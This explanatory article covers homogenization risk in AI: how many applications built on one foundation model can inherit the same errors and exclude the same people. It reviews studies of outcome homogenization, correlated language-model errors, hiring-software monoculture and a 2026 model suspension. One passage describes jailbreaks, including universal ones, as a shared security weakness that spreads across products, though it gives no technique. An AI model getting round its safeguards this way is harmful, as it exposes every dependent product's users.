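# Homogenization Risk: When Many Applications Depend on the Same Foundation Model

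## What does homogenization mean, and how can one model's flaw reach many applications?

Homogenization risk is the danger that many AI applications will fail together because they depend on the same underlying model and share its defects. TheJ worry took its present form in 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a long survey of what was then a new kind of AI system. The survey introduced the name "foundation model" for these systems and used "homogenization" to describe how whole fields were converging on a few of them.

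A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. The training usually needs no human labels. For example, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing words blanked out of ordinary sentences. Almost any text can supply such exercises, so its developers could train it on a great deal of text. Training gives a model general skill with language, images or code, and adaptation turns the model into an application with a particular job. A company can adapt a model by writing a prompt, which is an instruction in plain language. It can also train a small classifier on the model's outputs, or retrain the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, on examples of its own task.

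### From a shared method to a shared model

Bommasani and colleagues described the history of AI since the 1990s as a convergence in three steps. Before machine learning, programmers wrote out how a program should do its task. With machine learning, an algorithm worked that out from examples, and one generic algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. For language and vision, experts still had to design features by hand, meaning the measurements of a sentence or an image that the algorithm would work from. Around 2010, deep learning removed most of that work because neural networks could find useful features in raw pixels, and applications came to share an architecture, or network design. The last step came at the end of 2018, with BERT and its successors. Instead of training a new network for each task, developers increasingly adapted one that somebody else had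 already trained, so their applications shared the model itself.

Applications share different things at each step. Two banks that both use logistic regression share a method, but each trains on its own customers, so an oddity in one bank's records affects only that bank's model. If the banks instead adapt the same foundation model, they share billions of learned numbers and whatever mistakes those numbers encode. The 2021 definition of homogenization, "the consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems", covers all three steps, but the warning applies most strongly to the third. *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a follow-up essay by Bommasani and Liang, describes homogenization more narrowly as the repeated use of the same few models as the basis for many applications.

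Bommasani and colleagues reported that by 2021, almost all the best language-processing systems were derived from a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. This describes research at the time, not market shares today. They also pointed out that companies keep their deployment practices proprietary and often use private data, so outsiders cannot easily count the products built on a given model.

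Bommasani and Liang argued that an application inherits both the strengths and the defects of the model it is built on. An improvement to the model can therefore benefit every application at once, and fields with little data of their own, such as medicine, law and education, stand to gain the most. A defect may also spread to every application. They called this a "double-edged sword" because developers can concentrate their work on bias and robustness on a few models, much as a society maintains its infrastructure, but those models also become single points of failure.

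Flaws may spread more easily than repairs, though, because every copy of the model has the defect at release, while a repair has to reach each copy later. A company that uses the model through the developer's online service gets the repair when the developer switches versions, but one that downloaded the weights and retrained them keeps the flaw until it repeats the retraining on the repaired model.

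### Why emergence makes it worse

The Stanford group paired homogenization with emergence, the idea that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly constructing it. Their main example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in the prompt alone, an ability its developers had not specifically trained it for or anticipated.

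Engineers do not build emergent abilities by hand, so they don't know even roughly where to look for faults, and testers can only check for the failures they have thought of. A flaw may therefore be found only after hundreds of applications depend on the model. Because emergence makes it less certain what is wrong with a model and homogenization increases the harm each flaw can do, Bommasani and colleagues called aggressive homogenization "risky business".

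The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought emergence and homogenization were the right two themes but had not been followed far enough. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* uses emergence in a slightly different sense, to mean qualitative changes that appear, often quite suddenly, as a quantity such as model size grows. Steinhardt argued that homogenization adds inertia, because developers cannot easily change the enormous collections of text, images and code from which foundation models derive. Even well-known harmful stereotypes remained unfixed. Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, whereas institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. By the time a problem is plain, society may have built too much on top of the model to start over.

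This and the claim that one repair helps everyone can both be true, but of different repairs. A fix that the developer can make centrally, such as a better filter in front of the model, spreads fast, so a homogenized world may respond to some flaws more quickly. A fix that requires different training data, or requires thousands of companies to redo their adaptations, is slow, and Steinhardt had this kind in mind. The estimates rest on a few examples rather than systematic measurement, so they support the direction of the argument better than the size of the effect.

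### Monoculture

Much of the later research uses another term, algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones. Polyculture is the opposite, where they use different algorithms. Both words come from farming. A field of genetically identical plants is cheap to sow and harvest, but a disease that can kill one plant can kill them all. Computer security specialists applied the comparison to networks in which most machines run identical software, so one exploitable flaw exposes all of those machines to attack.

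The monoculture analogy fits outages well but errors less closely. Identical copies of a program have identical bugs, but two applications adapted from one foundation model are only similar, since each company has added its own prompts, data and checks. Monoculture can also do harm without a defect. A later theorem shows that decisions can get worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

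### Three routes from one model to many applications

A problem with a shared model can affect the applications built on it as an error that persists after adaptation, a security weakness, or the loss of the model itself. These need separate treatment because the evidence and remedies for each differ.

Suppose a language model has learned from its training text to associate gaps in employment with unreliability. A recruiter's résumé screener and a landlord's tenant-checking tool, built on that model by two unconnected companies, could then both mark down a person who left work for three years to care for a parent. How much the association affects each tool depends on how the company adapted the model. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the association still affects the output unless the prompt happens to counteract it. A small classifier that receives only the model's numerical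 summary of a text can't recover a distinction the summary has lost. Retraining the weights can weaken the association, or possibly remove it.

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in one place that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw in the foundation model, and in another that AI systems "might" inherit the biases of a few models. The more cautious claim has held up better, since later experiments found that inheritance depends on how a model is adapted.

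A security weakness spreads because an attacker who has found a way around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") can try it on every product that uses the model. Products can add their own defences, so the attempt may fail in some of them, but the attacker only has to find the jailbreak once. Developers do not expect to prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in use across the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones, which bypass a model's safeguards very broadly.

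The remaining route is loss of the service, and the clearest case so far occurred on the day that statement came out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just released Fable 5 for general use and offered Mythos 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but fewer guardrails, to a restricted group. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from supplying either model to any foreign national. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Amazon's cloud business, which resold the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".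 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies have Mythos 5 again in late June, and that Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1.

The effect on at least one dependent product is documented. GitHub added Fable 5 to Copilot, its assistant for programmers, on June 9, 2026, and suspended the model in every version of Copilot three days later (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available there, so Copilot kept working. This was a mild test, because hardly anyone had had time to build on Fable 5 and older substitutes from the same company were available. An order against a model that products had relied on for a year, or against everything one developer sells, would have been a more informative test.

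The case does show that the cause need not be technical and that one route can lead to another. According to Anthropic, the government acted because it believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a finding the company considered minor. Ordinary faults also spread from the provider to applications. On July 30, Fable 5 became unreliable in Copilot, and GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributes the problem to an "upstream model provider".

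### One failure a day, in two different worlds

Sharing a model does not necessarily cause more failures, but it changes how many happen at once. If 100 applications each fail on 1% of days, the expected number of failures per day is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether or not the applications have anything in common. The table compares applications that fail independently with applications that fail only when their shared model fails.

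| | Independent failures | Failures only through the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure at all | 36.6% | 99% |
| Days with 10 or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Days when all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

In the independent world, at least one application fails on most days, but ten would fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years. In the shared world, all the applications work on almost every day, and all of them fail on three or four days a year. A short record of the shared world would look excellent if it missed those days.

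The two worlds are the same for someone who uses only one application, but they differ for someone with a fallback. Two independent applications are both down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, but two that fail only through the same model are always down together, so the fallback doesn't help. The same arithmetic applies to people. If 100 employers each wrongly reject 1% of good applicants, independently, practically no good applicant is rejected by all of them. But if they all use one screening model and its errors are the only errors, every employer rejects the same 1% of good applicants.

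Real cases lie between the two columns. If half of each application's failures came through the shared model, all 100 would fail together on about 0.5% of days, or roughly two days a year. Sharing a model may also lower the failure rate. If pooled effort made the shared model twice as reliable as the separate ones, the total number of failures would halve, but there would still be days when every application failed at once.

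### Separate systems with the same weakness

This matters to insurers because spreading risk over many clients works only to the extent that the clients' losses are unrelated. On November 23, 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report, *The AI resilience challenge*. According to the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), the report's main contention is that AI systems that look independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

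*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report that separates two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure, so one disruption hits them all. The report cites as a precedent the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to a cybersecurity product disabled about 8.5 million devices, though AI had no direct part in it. Correlation means that systems with no provider in common still fail alike because their data, design or decision logic are similar. Nothing goes offline, and the pattern may become visible only later, in complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits against unconnected firms.

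This evidence is fairly thin. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them executives at Zurich itself, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that they did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The distinction is still useful because it shows two ways a count of suppliers can mislead. A firm that buys from three vendors may be buying the same model three times, and even if it deliberately chooses three different models, all three may give the same wrong answer. Zurich recommends that companies map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, which would reveal a shared model. Such a map would help much less when models built separately by different developers err on the same cases, because finding those shared errors requires comparing the models' answers case by case.

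## Does sharing data or a base model make systems fail the same people?

Five contributors to the 2021 survey made this kind of case-by-case comparison in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). They tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems sharing training data or a model will produce more systemic failures. A systemic failure occurs when every system a person deals with fails that person. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which this happens across a population.

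### Scoring shared failure

A raw count of systemic failures would mislead, because inaccurate systems fail many of the same people by chance alone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divided the observed rate by the rate that chance predicts:

outcome homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

Suppose two lenders' models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 5%, the score is 5% ÷ 1% = 5. A score of 1 means the overlap is what unrelated errors would produce, and a score of 0 means no applicant was wrongly rejected by both models.

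The highest possible score depends on the failure rates, so comparing scores across settings requires care. Two models cannot both fail more people than either fails alone. When each fails 10% of people, complete overlap is 10% and the score cannot exceed 10% ÷ 1% = 10. When each fails 40%, the baseline is 16%, so the maximum is 40% ÷ 16% = 2.5. A score of 2.5 therefore means complete overlap between two models with 40% failure rates, but only a quarter of the possible overlap between two models with 10% rates. The score also varies with failure rates when the correlation is the same. The lenders' score of 5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, but two models that each fail 40% of people would score only about 1.7 at that correlation. Bommasani and colleagues considered using correlation but preferred the ratio because it is simpler.

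A score above 1 is also weak evidence of sharing on its own. Some cases, such as a blurred photograph, are hard for any system, so even two systems that share nothing will tend to fail on them together. Comparing scores in one setting while changing how much the systems share is more informative, and the 2022 experiments did this.

### Shared training data

The data-sharing tests used 1,000 German credit records and US Census survey data on 3.6 million people. With the Census data, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether the person had health insurance. A person counted as a systemic failure if all three models were wrong about them. The tests used the German data to predict whether a loan was good or bad and whether its amount exceeded 2,000.

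In one condition, all the models trained on the same sample of people. In the other, each model trained on its own sample of the same size from the same population, and no person appeared in more than one sample. Only the sharing of data differed between the conditions. The researchers repeated the comparison with logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. They averaged 25 trials at each sample size, with five training runs on each of five samples.

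Joint failures were generally more common when the models shared their data, but accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions, so an auditor who checked each model separately would have missed the difference. Logistic regression on the Census data was a partial exception, sometimes giving equal or higher homogenization scores with separate samples. The Census gap was clearest when samples were small. On the German data and a dataset of 21,790 law students, a gap remained even after the error rates had stabilized. Bommasani and colleagues warned that these trends can be unstable, because few people are failed by every model and small changes in training can change which people those are.

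Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically how shared data can produce shared failures. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified applicants with unusual careers. A training sample of 1,000 people then has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody from the group. If three employers share one sample, all three miss the group 37% of the time, but if they use separate samples, all three miss it only about 5% of the time (0.37³). Retraining on the shared sample cannot fix this, because the sample holds no information about the group. For errors that come from randomness in the training process, Cohen and colleagues show that training several models on the same data with different random choices can make joint failure less likely.

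The Census tests also showed more homogenization among individuals than among racial groups, whose scores stayed near 1. A small example from the 2022 paper shows how fairness checks that compare only group averages can miss people whom every model fails. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, Bob and Bernardo to another. Two models both fail Alice and Bob but get the other two people right. Each model fails half of each group, so the group score is 1. But both models fail the same half of the individuals, twice the 25% expected by chance, so the individual score is 2.

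### Shared foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues expected outcomes to be more homogeneous when adaptation left more of the shared foundation model unchanged. Training a classifier on top of an unchanged model should therefore homogenize outcomes more than retraining the whole foundation model. They expected models trained from scratch to be the least homogeneous, because those models share no foundation model.

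The opposite happened with images. The researchers used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, to predict whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. Models with CLIP's architecture that were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs were the most homogeneous. Classifiers trained on top of CLIP came next, and fully retrained versions of CLIP were the least homogeneous.

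In the language tests, the researchers adapted RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks, using texts that included film reviews, news articles and posts from a white-supremacist forum. Here, training only a classifier on top of the model produced more homogeneity than retraining the whole model, as predicted. The researchers also tried BitFit, which retrains only the bias terms, the constants a network adds at each step. BitFit left 99.92% of the weights unchanged, yet it produced about as much homogeneity as full retraining. The number of weights two systems share therefore poorly predicts how similar their failures will be.

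These language results have two limitations. The four tasks used different texts, so no individual appeared in all of them, and the researchers could only compare groups of texts by the gendered words they contained. They also did not train any language models from scratch, so they could test whether one way of adapting RoBERTa was more homogenizing than another, but not whether using RoBERTa was more homogenizing than not using it.

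Bommasani and colleagues suggested that data sharing may have had a stronger effect than model sharing on the image result. The models trained from scratch learned only from the celebrity photographs, so they may have picked up the same peculiarities of that collection. CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, which may have protected its adapted versions from those peculiarities. This explanation is plausible and fits the data-sharing results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

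Bommasani and colleagues called their model-sharing results mixed, but later papers often summarize them too strongly. In the only test that compared a shared foundation model with none, the shared model gave less homogeneous outcomes. Yet Cohen and colleagues describe the work as support for the view that widespread use of one foundation model worsens systemic exclusion. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) credits it with documenting that independently deployed models give the same individuals the same decisions, although it studied research datasets and no deployed systems. Evidence from real hiring came later, when *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reported systemic rejection above the independence baseline.

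### Ten copies of one language model

CLIP and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and the 2022 tests did not include adaptation by prompting. More recent experiments measure how much independent judgment several systems can provide when they all run on the same language model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which traders buy shares in the answer they believe is right, so the price combines their judgments. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They bet on questions with one true and one false answer, taken from a benchmark of common misconceptions.

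The copies' errors had an average correlation of about 0.70. To translate this into a number of independent forecasters, consider the average of N forecasts whose errors are equally variable and have correlation ρ with each other. The variance of the average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N times that of a single forecast. With independent forecasts it would be 1 ÷ N. The number of independent forecasters that would give the same precision is therefore:

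effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies and the more exact correlation (ρ) of 0.696, the effective number is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.696) = 1.38. Adding more copies barely raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1.44 here. Consistent with this, markets of five to 40 copies got between 66% and 70% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

The formula treats every pair of copies as equally correlated and uses right and wrong answers in place of market prices, so 1.4 is an approximation. The traders could also see the current price, which might have made their answers more similar. But when copies of Llama answered separately, their errors had a correlation of 0.59, making ten copies equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

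Copies of a model can make the same mistakes without ever communicating. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes this correlation to some questions being harder for the model than others. If a model has a 95% chance of answering one question correctly and a 5% chance on another, most of its copies will get the first right and the second wrong. Adding copies only makes the majority vote more certain to match the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

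Sharing cannot explain all of the 0.70 correlation, because some questions are hard for every model. Begin and colleagues ran four model families separately and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The difference of 0.28 is a better estimate of what a shared model adds. Even ten models with a correlation of 0.40 would count as only 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations between different models that share a provider or base architecture.

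Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference training. Developers usually train a model first on examples of good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The second stage makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Begin and colleagues compared published versions of the same models from before and after this stage, and they argue that it concentrates a model's answers so that separate copies give the same one. The effective numbers below are calculated with their formula for ten copies.

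| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Effective forecasters before | Effective forecasters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The Princeton model shows the largest change, but before preference training it got only 54.3% of questions right, close to guessing. Random guesses are uncorrelated, so its low starting figure may not reflect useful independence. The Tulu comparisons are more convincing. In the 70-billion-weight Tulu model, preference training also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the copies made fewer mistakes, though the mistakes were more alike.

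*The Alignment Tax* (2026) supports the same conclusion but suggests that the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. It measured how often all of a model's sampled answers to a question fell into a single cluster. Over one full training process, the share of questions where this happened rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. In a breakdown by stage, preference training raised the share from 1.5% to 4.0% for Zephyr, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% for Tulu 3. The market study's best evidence came from Tulu 3, so the size of the effect seems to depend on whether one measures errors on two-way questions or similarity between freely written answers.

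### Changing the adaptation and keeping the model

Copies with the same instructions are an extreme case, since two companies would normally write different prompts. The evidence suggests that using different prompts changes less than one might hope. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly four language models associated 40 occupations with men or women, before and after prompting them to do a task. For every model, the biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. A simple prompt did reduce the average bias of Llama 3 70B from about 22% to 10%, but broadly the same occupations leaned the same way. The correlation was weaker for some other characteristics, and as low as 0.42 for nationality.

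Earlier studies mostly found little connection between a model's biases before and after retraining. This may mean that retraining disrupts biases more than prompting does, but many of those studies measured bias differently at the two stages, which could have hidden a real connection.

In other comparisons, too, changing the model affected results more than changing the prompt. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) varied how a prompt conveyed a user's background, for example through a name or an explicit statement. Results correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 across these cues and at 0.68 to 0.88 across models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used language models to look for errors in other work. Two sessions shared 52% to 62% of their findings when they used the same model, and 37% to 46% when they used different models. Changing the context given to one model had no clear effect.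 These overlaps also depend on how many errors each model finds, so they are only suggestive. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one text-classification task, where the greatest overlaps in errors were between runs of one model with different prompts.

Assigning roles gives less consistent results. Begin and colleagues gave their ten traders roles such as sceptic, Bayesian and domain expert, which lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) gave copies of one model the personas of different medical specialists. The change was much smaller, from 0.690 to 0.648 with one model and from 0.667 to 0.644 with another, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases. Perhaps telling copies how to reason makes them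 differ more than giving them a job title does, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

Retraining the weights allows for more variety, though a long period of shared training still limits it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models, then split each into branches partway through and trained each branch on the remaining text in a different order. If two branches share a fraction s of their training, they lose roughly 0.857 × s^0.445 of the disagreement found between models trained separately from the start. Branches that share half their training lose about 63% of it, and by extrapolation those that share 90% lose about 82%. LoRA, a low-compute form of adaptation that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

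These branches all learned from the same text. Two companies would retrain a model on their own data, so real applications might differ more, depending on how different the data are. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes 261 adapted models that predict brain activity. Using another architecture made their errors usefully different, but using another subset of the training data, another random seed or a larger LoRA addition barely changed them.

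*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that retraining a model on people's actual answers made its output much more varied. In 929 simulated runs of a decision experiment, an unmodified model produced 19 distinct patterns of belief, compared with 340 among the human participants. Every version retrained on small samples of human answers produced at least 200. These figures measure variety within one model's output, so two applications retrained this way could still make many of the same mistakes.

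Whether a flaw survives retraining may depend on when the model acquired it. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested which biases persisted when questions were reworded for a retrained version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. The persistent biases usually matched the answer the model had preferred before retraining, while biases that depended on the wording more often came from the retraining. If this holds for other models, separately retrained applications are most likely to share the biases that are hardest to remove by changing a prompt.

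## Do deployed systems and separately built language models fail together?

The 2022 experiments tested models that the researchers had built themselves. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for shared failures in products that companies were selling. They used another team's audit of nine services from firms including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three services judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised the emotion on a face, and three recognised spoken commands. The auditors ran them on eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022.

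On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. On one set of recordings, their individual failure rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%.

Improvements to one service did little to reduce the failures shared by all three. On average, cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix. When Amazon's service for judging texts improved on one dataset, it fixed its errors on 78 texts that all three services had got wrong. It also made new errors on 78 texts that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same.

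Some cases may be hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overlap only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they considered extreme. But when they compared two dermatologists with two diagnostic models on 656 images of skin lesions, the doctors' results overlapped more than the models'. Because such overlap can occur without a shared algorithm, the largest study of real hiring decisions is also hard to interpret.

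### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The classifier then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to consider anyone the software did not recommend. By that standard, pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average.

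The researchers calculated the independence baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaging the results over everyone who made the same number of applications. If every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people who made four applications would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). In fact, 10% were. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, a figure that appears in the paper's abstract but represents only about 21 people. The 10% figure is much firmer because 35,712 people made four applications. The share of people rejected from every position they applied to exceeded the baseline at every number of applications the researchers examined.

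Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. This happened to very few applicants, so most of the excess came from different models that gave the same people similar results. Pymetrics had built all the models by the same method, and they used the same game results, which the company stored and reused for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could therefore carry that result into every application for most of a year. Letting people play again for each employer might have reduced the excess without changing the models.

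The models always give the same output for the same input, so pymetrics could score people for jobs they had never applied to. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers drew each person's simulated applications only from models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. People then needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. The figure of 25 is imprecise, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person and a few very unlucky applicants could change it.

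The researchers also tested for racial disparities with the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use. Under this rule, a position shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is within the rule. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants after a correction for running many tests, and 17.6% did without it. The positions in the 10.6% received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This is a serious finding, but it is weak evidence about monoculture, since one employer with its own software could produce the same disparity.

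### Would independent employers have agreed too?

To argue that the shared vendor mattered, the researchers compared the pymetrics results with those of an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, suggests from this contrast that "market concentration matters".

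The comparison is weaker than it looks. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, which gives independent employers a reason to agree. The fictitious applicants mostly lacked these differences, because the economists had made their résumés equally appealing apart from the characteristics they wanted to test, such as race, gender and age. The economists also did not usually send one résumé to several companies, so the hiring researchers counted résumés as the same applicant if they matched on first name, last name and nine other details.

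Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that every employer independently rejects 20% of the strong ones and 64% of the weak ones. The overall rejection rate is 42%, about the same as pymetrics's. The baseline for four rejections is 0.42⁴ = 3.1%, but the share of applicants rejected by all four employers is (0.20⁴ + 0.64⁴) ÷ 2 = 8.5%. Ordinary differences between applicants could therefore explain most of a 10% rate, even without a shared vendor.

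The pymetrics classifiers rejected the same people more often than chance predicts, but the data do not show how much of this the vendor caused. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not check whether the classifiers picked good employees. The classifiers were small models trained on game results, and none of them adapted a foundation model. They are therefore direct evidence about reliance on one vendor, but apply to reliance on one foundation model only by analogy.

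### The same wrong answers

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can choose among many developers, which should help if the developers' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do, using published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

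On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, so the chance rate is much lower. Kim and colleagues then estimated how much more often two models matched if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were more accurate. The accuracy row below adds up their estimates for two models each one standard deviation above average.

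| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Rate expected from random choice | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Added by the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added by the same base architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Added if both are more accurate | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered most, with more accurate models tending to share more errors. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to combine the best models from several companies. On Hugging Face, a common developer or architecture mattered somewhat more. Models from different companies may also not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

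Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five developers score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that were filling the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the same share as if five or six firms had chosen independently. Limiting the firms to one developer's models, or to each developer's latest model, raised that share only slightly.

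Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but far more remained than if the models had made independent choices. Some of the remaining exclusion may be justified, because a résumé that is a poor match for a job should be rejected everywhere. The simulation also doesn't account for the number of jobs being fixed, which changes who benefits from uniformity.

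### How much agreement should one expect?

The chance rate in these comparisons assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but many test questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others. If two unrelated models each picked that answer in 75% of their errors and each of the other two wrong answers in 12.5%, they would give the same answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both got wrong, almost exactly the Helm figure.

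Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this kind of problem in mind. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the earlier study. They borrowed a model from educational testing, where examiners have to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

probability of a correct response = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the language model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also capture which wrong answers models were likely to choose. They then measured whether two models agreed more than the formula predicted.

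When item difficulty, d, was set to zero for every item, the models' results were strongly correlated. When d could vary between items, the correlations shrank greatly and some became slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent monoculture arises because the same questions are hard for different models.

The second experiment shows why that conclusion may be premature. The formula estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own results, because nobody knows it in advance. Jo and colleagues first fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have much in common, and found almost no excess correlation. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added other companies' models to the Helm analysis. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the formula labels the affected questions as hard, and only results from a model without that blind spot can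 show that they aren't.

They got the same result with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only when the sample included other kinds of model.

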